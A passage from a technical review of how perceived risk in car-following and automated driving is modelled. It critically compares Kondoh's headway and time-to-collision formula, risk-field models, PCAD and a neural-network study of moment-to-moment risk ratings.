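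THW is a sensible measure of latent risk. If two cars are travelling at the same speed and the lead car brakes, a following car that brakes just as hard will avoid a collision only if it starts braking within the THW. At a THW of 1.0 s, a driver who takes 1.2 s to react will hit the lead car, even if the gap closes slowly at first.

In his dissertation, Kondoh gives a = 1 and b = 5, based on a simulator experiment described below. Both terms are divided by the gap, so the formula equals (own speed + 5 × closing speed) ÷ gap. The table applies it to situations where the following car travels at 27.8 m/s.

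| Situation | 1/THW | 5/TTC | Risk feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: gap 27.8 m, closing at 5.6 m/s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same gap, no closing | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gap doubled to 55.6 m, closing at 5.6 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Same gap, lead car pulling away at 2.8 m/s | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standing queue 139 m ahead | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the worked example, closing on a slower car at 20 km/h doubles the felt risk, and doubling the gap halves it. The formula therefore predicts that closing at that speed from 2 s behind feels as risky as following steadily at 1 s.

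The queue scores much lower than the worked example, although approaching it is more dangerous. The formula has no term for how hard the car must brake or how severe a crash would be. The value for a lead car that is pulling away is extrapolated, because the experiment that produced the weights included no such scene.

### Does the formula match the ratings?

To combine the two terms, Kondoh had ten men compare, again by magnitude estimation, how risky different scenes at 100 km/h felt. The scenes covered four headways (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 s) and three values of 1/TTC (0, 0.15 and 0.30 per second). Each scene lasted 2.5 s and ended at the intended headway and 1/TTC, because pilot tests had shown that people judged an approach by the last thing they saw. Kondoh then scaled all the answers so that the perceived risk of steady following at 1.0 s equals 1.

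The table gives the average ratings, with the values from the formula (a = 1, b = 5) in brackets.

| THW | No closing | 1/TTC = 0.15 per s | 1/TTC = 0.30 per s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 0.59 (0.50) | 1.07 (1.25) | 1.34 (2.00) |
| 1.5 s | 0.76 (0.67) | 1.21 (1.42) | 1.38 (2.17) |
| 1.0 s | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.27 (1.75) | 1.61 (2.50) |
| 0.5 s | 1.84 (2.00) | 1.96 (2.75) | 1.88 (3.50) |

Without closing, the formula does well. With closing, it is too high in all eight cells, by between 17% and 86%. Between no closing and 0.30 per second, the ratings at headways of 1.0 s or more rise by 2.0 to 2.5 points for each unit of 1/TTC, about half as fast as b = 5 implies. At 0.5 s they barely rise at all. Kondoh notes that closing had little influence at short headways, but he still reports a = 1 and b = 5 as the weights that fit these results. (The comparison with the formula here is simple arithmetic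 on his published averages and not an analysis of his own.)

The choice of scale doesn't explain the mismatch. At a headway of 2.0 s, the strongest closing made the scene feel 2.3 times as risky as no closing, but the formula predicts 4 times. A least-squares fit to the twelve averages gives a ≈ 0.84 and b ≈ 2.5. Leaving out the scenes at 0.5 s raises a to about 1.0 and leaves b at about 2.5. In the worked example, the ratings suggest that closing at 20 km/h makes the scene feel about 1.4 times as risky, not twice.

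The set-up may explain part of the shortfall. If the closing speed was constant within each scene, a scene that ended at 0.30 per second began with a gap 1.75 times as long as at the end, while the steady scene showed the final gap throughout. People who judged the whole scene would therefore have found the closing scenes less risky than the last moment alone. But the gap shrank by the same proportion at every headway, so this can't explain why closing made almost no difference at 0.5 s. People may already have rated a steady 14 m gap at 100 km/h about as risky as they were willing to rate any scene.

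Another possibility is that people respond mainly to the larger of the two risks, not their sum. Moderate closing would then add little to the risk they feel at a very short headway. The larger of 1/THW and 5/TTC differs from the twelve ratings by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.50 for the published sum and 0.19 for the best-fitting sum. However, it is too low for moderate closing at long headways, where it gives 0.75 and the ratings are 1.07 and 1.21. Twelve averages from ten men are too little data to show which rule is right, but they fit the published formula poorly.

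*SEIDM* (2026), a model for controlling how automated vehicles follow others, uses a rule of this kind. It compares a safe headway divided by the actual THW with 2.7 s divided by the TTC. It mostly takes the larger of the two, blends them when they are nearly equal, and makes the car slow down when the result exceeds 1. It includes headway because TTC can miss the danger of a short gap when the two vehicles' speeds are nearly equal. The model was designed for safe control, not to predict what passengers feel, so it is not evidence about perceived risk.

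Whatever the right way to combine them, both terms describe only movement along the line between two cars. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) criticizes the whole group of models for this limitation. A later section covers vehicles that also move sideways.

### Closing while the car does the driving

Most of these participants imagined themselves as drivers, although a computer often held their speed. Studies with ACC suggest that closing on the car ahead has a similar effect when people know the car is in control. Wada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Time-Gap Settings of Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, measured felt risk in field experiments in which the lead car slowed ahead of a car using ACC, and based their model of the ratings on 1/TTC.

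In the simulator experiment *Driver's Risk Feeling in Car-Following Situation using Adaptive Cruise Control*, 43 people used ACC on winter roads while the car ahead suddenly slowed. Felt risk depended on time to collision (TTC), but it was also higher on snow and ice than on a dry road, and higher in a left-hand curve than on a straight road. A formula based only on time headway (THW) and TTC would give the same value on ice as on dry asphalt.

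In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers in a simulator caught up with slower vehicles in manual driving and at two levels of automation. They signalled to overtake when 1/TTC was 0.10 per second in manual driving and 0.09 with automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The headway at that moment did differ between the two levels of automation (2.98 s and 3.29 s). So drivers seem to have acted at about the same degree of looming with and without automation. This is only indirect evidence about perceived risk, because they were choosing a comfortable moment to overtake and did not rate how risky it felt.

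### When people brake

Kondoh also used braking as a sign of felt risk, assuming that drivers brake when they don't want the risk to rise any further. That assumption fits Fuller's theory better than zero-risk theory, in which drivers brake to keep a learned margin and usually feel no risk. Braking is also a rather late sign. On the Japanese motorway, the ten men took their foot off the accelerator 4,004 times as the lead car came closer, but braked only 49 times.

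The eight men from the detection experiment went through the same scenes again, this time braking when they normally would. They decided to brake at about the same 1/TTC with starting gaps of 30, 40 and 60 m, but at a lower 1/TTC with a gap of 20 m. Kondoh sees this as support for his formula, because at 20 m (a THW of 0.72 s) the headway already feels risky, so a lower closing speed is enough to prompt braking.

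The lower 1/TTC at 20 m fits that explanation, but the constant 1/TTC at longer gaps does not. If the men braked whenever a/THW + b/TTC reached a fixed level, with b five times a, the 1/TTC at braking would be about 0.09 per second lower from 30 m than from 60 m. That is a large difference, given that the men's individual averages ranged from about 0.11 to 0.25. The pattern looks more like a response to whichever risk is worse.

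In a test in real traffic, 15 people aged 24 to 81 drove a 35 km loop of freeways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Kondoh took 329 occasions on which they braked after following another vehicle for at least 4 s, and drew a line near the highest 1/TTC at which anyone braked at each headway. The line is approximately 1/THW + 4/TTC = 2. At a THW of 1.0 s, drivers had almost always started to brake by the time TTC fell to 4 s.

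Kondoh considers this compatible with his simulator formula, whose weights he gives elsewhere in the dissertation as 1 and 4. He suggests that drivers feel uncomfortable braking beyond the line, but he did not ask them. He also based the line on very few events. He divided the 329 occasions into bands of headway and used the most extreme 1% in each, which in most bands can hardly be more than one event.

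Drivers differ far more in when they brake than in when they notice that they are closing on the vehicle ahead. In the simulator, the most cautious of the eight men decided to brake at a 1/TTC of about 0.11 per second and the least cautious at more than 0.25. Kondoh concludes that people see looming in much the same way but differ in how much of it they accept. In a later simulator experiment with 12 men, drivers' average 1/TTC at braking ranged from 0.06 to 0.15 per second, and their average 1/THW from 0.32 to 1.08. The two averages did not rise and fall together across drivers, so a single weighting of 1/TTC and 1/THW could not suit everyone.

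He therefore divided each term by the driver's own typical value at braking. The standard formula correctly distinguished braking from merely releasing the accelerator in 87% of cases, and the individual version in 99%. He took the individual values from the same drives he used for the test, which inflates the result, but the individual version also did better on recordings of 50 American drivers in everyday traffic. So it describes well when a particular person brakes, but pedal data can't show whether it also describes how much risk that person feels.

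In the worked example, 1/TTC is 0.2 per second, so contact is 5 s away if the closing speed stays the same. The most cautious of the eight men would have decided to brake 9 s before contact, so he would already be slowing down. The least cautious would see no reason to brake until about 4 s before contact.

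## Do gap and closing speed explain perceived risk outside simple car-following?

THW and 1/TTC account for a merging car only once it counts as the lead car, and they also miss perceived risk in other common situations. When a lead car starts to brake hard, 1/TTC is still zero. People in the following car may also dislike how close they come to a van standing just beside the lane, even though their car will pass it without contact.

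*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* adds that a braking lead car may make people feel at risk before the gap starts to shrink quickly. The feeling may ease once their own car brakes too, even while the gap is still shrinking.

Three models are meant to cover situations beyond simple car-following. For each point on the road, the driver's risk field multiplies the driver's estimate of the chance that the car will end up there by how bad that would be. The perceived probabilistic risk field multiplies the energy of a possible crash by its estimated probability. The potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD) model measures how much a car would have to change its velocity to avoid a collision.

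### The driver's risk field

The field began as a map of where obstacles worry people. For *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink placed obstacles at 77 positions (seven distances by eleven sideways offsets) in a fixed-base simulator and recorded people's ratings and how sharply they steered. The resulting field weakens with distance from the car, both ahead and to the side.

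Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the map into a formula that moves with the car. On a straight road, the value of the field x metres ahead and y metres to the side is

h × exp(−y² ÷ 2σ²), where h = s × (x − v × t)² and σ = m × x + c

Here v is the car's own speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and s sets the field's overall height. The width σ starts at c, about a quarter of the car's width, and grows with distance at the rate m. The field reaches as far as the car will travel in t seconds, and steering bends and widens it. A second map gives each object a penalty, such as 0 for road and 500 for the ground beside it. The risk estimate is the sum, over all points, of the field multiplied by the penalty.

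Kolekar and colleagues took the idea of multiplying probability by consequence from Näätänen and Summala, along with the threshold they added. Their simulated driver aims for a desired speed and makes corrections only when the risk estimate would pass a set level. It behaved much like the human drivers in published studies in seven scenarios, including curves, parked cars, car-following and overtaking. They chose its settings to match the driving of one 25-year-old volunteer.

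If the driver in the earlier example, travelling at 27.8 m/s with a gap of 27.8 m, looks 3 s ahead, the field reaches 83 m, and its height at the lead car is 44% of its height at the front bumper. The distance x to the lead car is v × THW, so the height there is s × v² × (t − THW)², where t is the look-ahead time. This height depends on the car's own speed and on THW but, like THW itself, not on the lead car's speed.

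The field also extends to the sides. With the settings from the test-track study below, its value 27.8 m ahead and 2 m to the side is still about 9% of its value straight ahead. A van that the model assigns a high cost can therefore raise the estimate from outside the lane.

### Twelve laps on a test track

Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, tested the risk field in a real car, a Nissan Leaf. Eight male Nissan test drivers, 44 years old on average, drove five laps themselves. On another day they sat at the wheel while the car drove 12 laps. The track had nine sectors of curves, one with a van parked just outside the lane, and two right-angled intersections.

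The drivers thought aloud instead of using a handheld rating device because Nissan's safety committee wanted them free to take over at any time. Kolekar and colleagues marked a sector as risky if the driver took over or said something that indicated danger or discomfort. They then compared each label with the highest risk estimate in that sector.

In the curves, the share of risky sectors rose from almost none at low estimates to almost all at high ones, and an S-shaped function fitted this pattern with an r² of 0.98. For the parked van, r² was 0.59. The intersections gave no clear result because the estimate never became high there.

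The r² of 0.98 measures how well the curve fits 14 points, each of which averages the eight drivers' results within one band of the risk estimate. Because of this averaging, it doesn't show how often the model was wrong about what a particular driver felt in a particular sector. The van result rests on eight such points from 95 passes.

Many of the complaints were about being too close to something. In two of the curved sectors, the car ran close to the kerb, the estimated risk was high, and several drivers objected. In the sharpest curve, the car slowed considerably and the estimated risk stayed low. At the intersections, some drivers complained or took over even though the estimated risk was low. The field covers only physical objects, so an intersection counts as a wide patch of free road, but people slow down there because traffic might appear.

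The test car was the only thing moving on the track, so the study can't show how people react to closing on a moving lead car. People in the automated car did react to a kerb and a parked van, which THW and TTC to a lead car don't account for. The drivers were also professionals certified to operate the test vehicle, and ordinary owners might object earlier or later than they did.

### Crash energy times probability

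The perceived probabilistic risk field adapts a model from *Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment* (2020), which estimates actual risk for safety analysis and the design of driving automation. For moving vehicles, the risk is

½ × M × β² × (closing speed)² × p

M is the mass of the following car, β is the other vehicle's mass divided by the combined mass of the two, and p is the estimated probability of a collision. To estimate p, the model calculates the acceleration the other vehicle would need for the two to meet 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 s from now. It then finds the likelihood of each acceleration from a bell curve centred on the other vehicle's current acceleration, and uses the highest of the four.

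In the worked example, the lead car would have to brake at about 2.5 m/s² for the cars to collide in 3 s. If the cars had equal speeds and the same gap, it would have to brake at 6.2 m/s². With the spread that fits the merging data described below (2.0 m/s²), the harder braking is about fifty times less likely. Closing speed therefore raises both the energy and the probability of a collision, while gap affects only the probability.

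For stationary objects, the model replaces p with a term that falls exponentially with distance but never drops below 0.001, so the model always predicts at least a little risk.

### PCAD: how hard it would be to get out of the way

PCAD builds on Fuller's theory that the feeling of risk rises with the difficulty of the driving task. In PCAD, that difficulty is the smallest change in velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take the car off a collision course.

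PCAD first determines whether the vehicles are on a collision course. In navigation, another craft is on a collision course if its bearing (the direction in which it is seen) stays the same as it comes nearer. Since cars have width, PCAD uses the bearings between the front corners of the following car and the rear corners of the other vehicle. The two will collide if some of these bearings turn left and others turn right while the distance shrinks, but the following car will pass to one side if all turn the same way.

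Next, the model finds the set of safe velocities, which are those that would keep the following car off a collision course, given the other vehicle's position and motion. If the car's current velocity is in this set, the difficulty is zero. Otherwise, the difficulty is the distance, in metres per second, from the current velocity to the nearest safe one.

In the simplest example in the paper, a car travels at 16.67 m/s (60 km/h) and the lead car, 50 m ahead, at 8.33 m/s (30 km/h). The closing speed is 8.33 m/s and the TTC is 6 s. Braking to match the lead car would take a change of 8.33 m/s, whether the gap is 50 m or 10 m. But the car could also steer around it. If both cars are 1.8 m wide, it must move 1.8 m sideways within 6 s, which takes only 0.3 m/s. The nearest safe velocity is therefore a slight drift to one side, and the basic difficulty is 0.3 m/s. For any lead car straight ahead,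 it works out as

difficulty ≈ closing speed × car width ÷ gap = car width × 1/TTC

Because the model allows steering, gap and closing speed affect the basic difficulty equally, and in a single lane the basic difficulty is proportional to 1/TTC. If braking were the only way to avoid a collision, the basic difficulty would depend on closing speed alone.

Letting drivers escape so easily by moving sideways is also a weakness of the model. It considers one other vehicle and no road edges, so it treats a sideways drift of 0.3 m/s the same next to a crash barrier as on an empty road. It also weighs braking and steering equally, although its developers acknowledge that drivers do not.

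The difficulty measure improves on 1/TTC when the other car is not straight ahead. Suppose the other car is 27.8 m ahead in the next lane, with its centre 3.5 m to the left, and the closing speed is 5.6 m/s. If it stays in its lane, the following car will pass it and the difficulty is zero. If it drifts across at 0.7 m/s, it will be directly in front in 5 s, just as the following car reaches it. The bearings now indicate a collision, and the difficulty is about 0.36 m/s, the same as for a car already in the lane, while a measure based on the lead car would still show nothing.

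### What the corrections add

People anticipate changes in speed, so PCAD adjusts the velocities before it calculates the difficulty. The first adjustment multiplies each vehicle's acceleration by a short anticipation time and adds the result to its velocity. A braking lead car therefore counts as slower than it currently is.

The fitted values make this adjustment tiny. The anticipation time that best fits the merging data is 0.01 s for the other vehicle and 0.13 s for the following car. At 0.01 s, braking at 8 m/s² lowers the other vehicle's assumed speed by 0.08 m/s. In the fitted model, hard braking by the lead car therefore affects perceived risk almost entirely through the closing speed it then produces. This weakens the paper's claim that the results highlight the importance of acceleration.

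The adjustment for uncertainty is much larger. The other driver might brake or swerve, and the car's own control is imprecise. PCAD represents both with bell curves and adds to each vehicle's velocity the average over the half of its curve that would bring the two closer. The fitted spreads along the road are 4.28 m/s for the other vehicle and 0.80 m/s for the following car, which gives roughly 4 m/s of extra closing speed in total.

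The table shows how 4 m/s affects a few cases with a lead car straight ahead, again with cars 1.8 m wide and before any weighting for speed.

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Basic difficulty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's example | 50 m | 8.33 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| Twice the closing speed | 50 m | 16.67 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.74 m/s |
| Half the gap | 25 m | 8.33 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.89 m/s |
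| Equal speeds | 50 m | 0 | 0 | 0.14 m/s |
| Equal speeds, half the gap | 25 m | 0 | 0 | 0.29 m/s |

In a model without uncertainty, steady following carries no risk at any distance, which contradicts all the experiments on headway. Adding uncertainty gives steady following a risk that doubles when the gap halves. It also makes halving the gap raise the difficulty more than doubling the closing speed does.

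For a lead car straight ahead, the result is close to Kondoh's formula, in which risk feeling is (own speed + 5 × closing speed) ÷ gap. This is proportional to the closing speed plus a fifth of the car's own speed (4 m/s at 72 km/h), all divided by the gap. The two models are based on quite different ideas, but within one lane they use the same cues in similar proportions.

Finally, PCAD multiplies the difficulty by a weight, β × (own speed ÷ reference speed)^α, because a crash at higher speed is worse. Fitting the merging data gives α = 0.52, but this estimate is very uncertain because the car's speed varied little. Any value from 0 to 2.5 keeps the R² between 0.80 and 0.90. Kondoh's steady-following ratings rose in proportion to speed at a fixed gap, which suggests a value nearer 1.

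PCAD gives heavy vehicles a higher risk through the mass ratio β, and their width also raises the difficulty of avoiding a collision. For a lorry 2.5 m wide and ten times as heavy as the car, the formula gives slightly more than twice the risk of an ordinary car at the same gap and closing speed. Siebert and Wallis's passengers also wanted more room behind trucks. Neither of the datasets used to fit PCAD varied the type of vehicle, so the size of the effect is a guess.

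### Comparing the models with people's ratings

PCAD's developers used two sets of ratings to compare it with the two risk fields and with a regression that He and colleagues had fitted to gap and braking in merging events (a later section covers that experiment). The merging set has 414 post-event ratings from people supervising a simulated Level 2 car while others merged ahead and braked. The obstacle set has 2,496 ratings from the 77-position experiment, in which people drove manually at 25 m/s and a stationary obstacle suddenly appeared.

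The error below is the root mean square difference between the model's output and the rating, on a scale from 0 to 10. A model counts as detecting an event if its output is ever above zero. Computing time is per step.

| | PCAD | Regression | Probabilistic field | Driver's risk field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: error | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Merging: error with settings from the obstacle set | 2.37 | 7.72 | 4.86 | 5.14 |
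| Merging: events detected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging: computing time | 2.79 ms | 0.0002 ms | 6.14 ms | 1.30 ms |
| Obstacles: error | 2.27 | 3.20 | 3.34 | 2.17 |
| Obstacles: error with settings from the merging set | 2.28 | 3.20 | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Obstacles: events detected | 100% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacles: computing time | 6.70 ms | 0.0002 ms | 0.01 ms | 1.22 ms |

On each dataset, the model originally built from those data did slightly better than PCAD, but PCAD works on both. When the developers applied the settings from one dataset to the other, PCAD's error hardly changed, while the error of the driver's risk field doubled on merging events. The risk field's best look-ahead time was 1.2 s on one dataset and 8.1 s on the other, so it is hard to interpret as a property of drivers.

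The transfer test is less demanding than it looks. The developers rescaled every model's output to 0–10 within each set, so the test did not penalize predictions that were too high or too low overall. Stationary obstacles also supply values for only two of PCAD's seven settings.

All the errors are large for a ten-point scale. PCAD's predictions of individual ratings are typically off by more than two points, partly because people rate the same event differently. It predicts averages much better, with an R² of 0.90 for the mean rating of each event type in both sets, though the merging set has only 18 types, which is few for a model with seven settings. The 2023 preprint of *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* reports an R² of 0.58 for merging and 0.81 for obstacles without the uncertainty terms. These terms may improve the fit partly because they add settings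 to adjust, but the drop for merging is what one would expect if people feel at risk from a short gap before it starts to close.

The regression is a one-lane formula that registers only vehicles directly ahead. It detected 9% of the obstacle events, which matches the seven of 77 positions that were straight in front. People also gave risk ratings for the other 91%. The probabilistic field detected every event, but this means less because its formula can't produce a zero for a stationary object, and many of its values were close to zero.

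PCAD is slow because it finds the nearest safe velocity by trying many candidates on a grid. On an ordinary laptop processor, it needed about 3 to 7 ms per step for one other vehicle. A car that updates its estimate ten times a second has 100 ms per update, so one vehicle is no problem, but a busy motorway with a dozen might be. (The paper's text calls PCAD the slowest model on merging events, but its own figures give that place to the probabilistic field.)

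The obstacle ratings are also an imperfect measure of perceived risk in an automated car. People were steering themselves, and the obstacles appeared suddenly, so surprise must have added to what they felt. The paper describes the ratings as perceived risk in one passage and as the steering effort people thought they needed in another.

A larger set of ratings supports the weight that PCAD gives to gap and uncertainty. The doctoral thesis *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) used an online survey to collect ratings of 105 simulated motorway events, with merging, hard braking and lane changes, and trained neural networks to predict the ratings. The distance to other road users and the uncertainty of their behaviour stood out among the factors that shaped the predictions.

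## How does perceived risk rise and fall during an encounter?

Most of the ratings described so far give one number per encounter, and two very different experiences can get the same number. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reading minds on the road*, estimated how risky two six-second scenes felt from moment to moment. In one, a car followed another closely and nothing else happened. In the other, the lead car suddenly braked. Perceived risk peaked at nearly the same level in both scenes, at 5.4 out of 10 in the close following and 5.1 in the braking. Averaged over the six seconds, though, it was 5.4 in the close following, where it stayed near its peak throughout, and 2.8 in the braking, where it rose sharply and fell again.

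### Rating a drive six seconds at a time

The scenes come from the online survey that He also used in the doctoral thesis. Between July and September 2023, 2,164 licensed drivers, most of them in Europe, watched videos of an automated car on a simulated motorway. The videos covered 105 scripted events of four types.

| Type | Events | What happens | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 27 | The lead car brakes hard, then speeds up again | Distance (5, 15 or 25 m), cruising speed (80, 100 or 120 km/h), braking (2, 5 or 8 m/s²) |
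| Merge and brake | 27 | A car merges ahead from an on-ramp, then brakes hard | The same |
| Lane change | 24 | A car in the next lane moves towards the automated car's lane | Distance (5 or 15 m), sideways movement (1 m/s, 3 m/s, in stages, or aborted), ACC style (cautious, mild or aggressive) |
| Own merge | 27 | The automated car itself merges into dense traffic | The same as for hard braking |

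These settings determined the closing speed. Even the longest starting distance in the hard-braking events, 25 m, gives a THW of only 1.1 s at 80 km/h. Most people in the steady-following experiments would have rated that gap risky before any braking began.

Viewers watched each 30- or 36-second event in six-second clips. After each clip, they rated how risky the clip's most dangerous moment felt on a slider from 0 to 10. The survey did not measure trust, so it can't show whether a short fright or a long stretch of unease reduces trust in the car more.

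Each person watched 16 events, totalling 84 clips, and 141,628 ratings remained after screening. He, Li and colleagues describe this as 236 hours of continuous data, counting six seconds for each rating. The distinct footage lasts about 55 minutes. About 260 people rated each clip, which makes the average for each clip reliable.

If a person's ratings for an event correlated less than 0.3 with the average pattern for that event, He, Li and colleagues dropped them. About 22% of the 181,776 possible ratings (84 per person) are missing. The rule removes ratings from people who weren't paying attention, but also from people who watched carefully and found a different part of the event frightening. The remaining viewers therefore probably agree more about timing than people in general do.

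Of the settings, distance had by far the largest effect. In the hard-braking events, it accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 2% for cruising speed and less than 1% for how hard the lead car braked. Distance accounted for 17% in the merge-and-brake events, 14% in the own-car merges and 5% in the lane changes. The comparison slightly understates the effect of braking strength, which could only affect ratings from the clip in which the lead car braked onward, while distance could affect them from the start.

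### From clip ratings to a curve

One rating per six seconds is still coarse. To estimate what happened in between, He, Li and colleagues worked backwards from the ratings:

1. Each rating sets the highest point that the curve should reach during that clip, give or take a small tolerance. The rest of the clip stays open.
2. The script of each event gives the times at which manoeuvres begin, such as the moment when the lead car starts to brake or the merging car starts to move across. A response curve begins at each of these times.
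3. The response curves rise quickly and fade slowly. Their shapes come from the 25-person simulator experiment by He and colleagues, in which people pressed a sensor harder the less safe they felt.
4. A computer adjusts the heights of the response curves, the starting level and the speed of recovery for each person and event, until the highest point in every clip fits that person's rating. Where several response curves overlap, the estimate mostly follows the largest, because adding them up could produce peaks that nobody reported.

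Suppose someone rates the five clips of a hard-braking event 2, 2, 6, 4 and 2, and the lead car starts to brake after 13 seconds, just after the third clip begins. The curve stays near 2 until the braking starts, then climbs to 6 within the third clip. It has fallen to about 4 by the start of the fourth clip, so the rating of 4 reflects only the perceived risk left over from the third.

The heights in the finished curve come from the viewers' ratings, while the timing within a clip comes from the script and from the 25 people in the simulator. If real feelings rise more slowly or last longer than in the borrowed shape, the ratings can reveal it only when the difference carries over into the next clip. He, Li and colleagues (2025) published the ratings, the cars' motion and the software in *Data and code underlying the online perceived risk study*, so others can try different shapes.

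### Checking the curves

He, Li and colleagues tested the reconstructed curves on nine held-back simulator events, in which people had continuously reported their perceived risk through a sensor. The mean error between the reconstructed and reported curves was 0.29 points on the 10-point scale. The rank correlation, which measures whether two series put their high and low moments in the same order, was 0.72.

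These figures are good, but all nine events came from one type of encounter. The mean may also understate the errors at the most frightening moments, because it includes calm stretches, when people feel almost no risk and the estimate is unlikely to be far off. The same 25 people also supplied the shapes of the response curves. They sat at the wheel of a simulator with a brake pedal, while the online viewers could only watch.

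He, Li and colleagues argue that the check covers more than one type, because the curves for all four types combine the same few responses: to a vehicle that needs attention, to a lane change and to braking. This is plausible for merge and brake, but less obviously so for a driver who changes lanes in stages or gives up halfway, which the simulator experiment did not include.

### Short peaks and long plateaus

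The average and an index of concentration describe how the estimated risk is spread over a clip. The index is calculated by subtracting the clip's lowest value from the whole curve, then dividing the square of the mean by the mean of the squares. If risk jumps to a higher level, stays there and drops back, the index is the fraction of the clip spent at the higher level. An index of 0.5 is then equivalent to three seconds out of six, and lower values mean the risk is concentrated in a shorter part of the clip.

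The index in the table covers only clips in which the estimated risk changed. The last two columns give the level that risk exceeded for two thirds of the time and the level it exceeded for one third.

| Type | Clips with no change | Median index in the others | Exceeded two thirds of the time | Exceeded one third of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 40% | 0.63 | 1.85 | 2.51 |
| Merge and brake | 13% | 0.49 | 1.92 | 2.28 |
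| Lane change | 17% | 0.64 | 3.05 | 3.57 |
| Own merge | 40% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 2.51 |

Perceived risk stayed high longest during lane changes. Estimated risk was above 3 for two thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for the other event types. In merge and brake events, risk stayed close to 2 for much of the event and rose in bursts lasting the equivalent of about three seconds in a six-second clip. The bursts were shorter when the participant's own vehicle merged. The last column barely reflects how high these bursts went, because a spike of a second or two hardly changes it.

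The difference is clearest between clips with similar scores. Among clips that viewers rated at about 4, the median average risk was 3.30 when a car edged over from the next lane and 1.97 for merge and brake, so it was about two thirds higher for the lane changes. He, Li and colleagues see this as a sign of duration neglect, the tendency to judge an experience by its worst moment and ignore how long it lasted. But they had told viewers to rate the worst moment, so viewers who followed the instructions would have ignored duration anyway.

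Differences in level between the types also depend partly on a separate question, in which viewers judged how dangerous each type of situation is in general. He, Li and colleagues stretched or compressed the curves to match these judgements. This scaling does not affect the index.

In the clips without any change, the estimate is probably flat by construction, because the method has no response curve to add before the first scripted manoeuvre. The number of these clips is consistent with this. They average exactly two per event for hard braking (54 clips across 27 events) and for own merges, and exactly one per event for lane changes. The close following at the start of this section is one of these clips. Its estimate would have been 5.4 throughout whether people got used to the short gap during those six seconds or became more and more uneasy.

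### Predicting the curve from the cars' motion

He, Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the curves from 18 measurements of the cars' motion, such as gap, speeds, accelerations and closing speed. The network received each measurement's current value and its average over the previous 5 s. They tested it on events not used in training and compared it with the two physics-based models from the previous section, the driver's risk field and PCAD, which they had fitted to the same training events.

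On events left out of training, the network's root mean square error, averaged over events, was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the risk field. Many of these events differed from a training event only in, for example, how hard the lead car braked. A harder test left one of the four event types out of training entirely. The median error was then between 0.42 and 0.55, depending on which type was left out, close to the 0.45 after training on all four.

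The comparison still favours the network, which has about a million adjustable weights, while PCAD has seven settings. The network also has a memory of 5 s. The other two models respond only to the present moment, so their predictions drop at once when the lead car pulls away. The curves they have to match fade slowly because the estimation method gave them that shape, so some of the network's advantage must come from learning it. Because all three models had to predict these estimated curves, an error of 0.51 is the distance from an estimate of what people felt, and that estimate has its own errors.

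PCAD has a smaller error than the risk field, but the risk field's prediction correlated better with the estimated risk curve in all 78 events other than hard braking. In 13 of the 27 own merges, PCAD's correlation was negative, meaning its prediction tended to fall when the estimated risk rose. This is possibly because PCAD's output falls once the cars settle at the same speed, while the risk field stays high for as long as the gap is short. The risk field's settings are still hard to interpret, however, because its best look-ahead time ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 s depending on which events He, Li and colleagues used to fit it.

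### Which cues matter on the way up and on the way down

He, Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each of the network's 36 inputs contributed to the predicted risk. The inputs fall into two groups. Conflict cues (closing speed, accelerations and the braking needed to avoid a crash) describe how fast the situation is changing. Stability cues (the gap, the sideways distance and the speeds of the cars) describe the room available.

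When estimated risk was medium, conflict cues had 43% of the total influence on the prediction if risk was steady and 58% if it was rising. At high risk, their share was 40% if risk was steady and 59% if it was rising. Within single events, this increase was typically 13 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 24). While risk was falling, the share of the stability cues was typically 10 points higher than at the same level while risk was rising (interval 5 to 12).

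When a lead car brakes, the network's predicted risk rises mainly because the following car is closing on it. Once the speeds match again, a short gap keeps the predicted risk high. In an earlier version of the analysis, which constructed the curves differently, closing speed was important in hard braking and in merge and brake, but not in the other two types. A short gap raised the predicted risk in almost all types.

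The shift between phases is more informative than the shares themselves, because 20 of the 36 inputs are conflict cues and would together have 56% of the influence even if every input counted equally. Higher risk also made the network slightly more dependent on a single input, whose share grew by about one percentage point for each point of risk.

These results describe the fitted network and aren't direct evidence of what people look at or think about. He, Li and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence about the brain. Several inputs carry nearly the same information, so the split of credit between them is partly arbitrary. The curves also start to climb when the script has a car brake or change lanes, because the method places the response there. A network fitted to such a curve will tend to use the inputs that change at that moment, whatever the viewers were watching.

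(The earlier version had a more serious form of this problem. There, He, Li and colleagues used the cars' motion to place the peaks, and then predicted the curves from the same motion. The script now fixes the timing, but it also determines how the cars move.)

### Pupils and heart rate

Only the simulator experiment recorded pupil size and heart rate, with usable data from 22 people. He, Li and colleagues did not use these signals to construct the curves, so the signals can serve as a separate check on the curves' timing. For each of the nine held-back events, they shifted the average pupil or heart-rate trace up to 3 s earlier or later and noted the shift at which it best matched the estimated risk.

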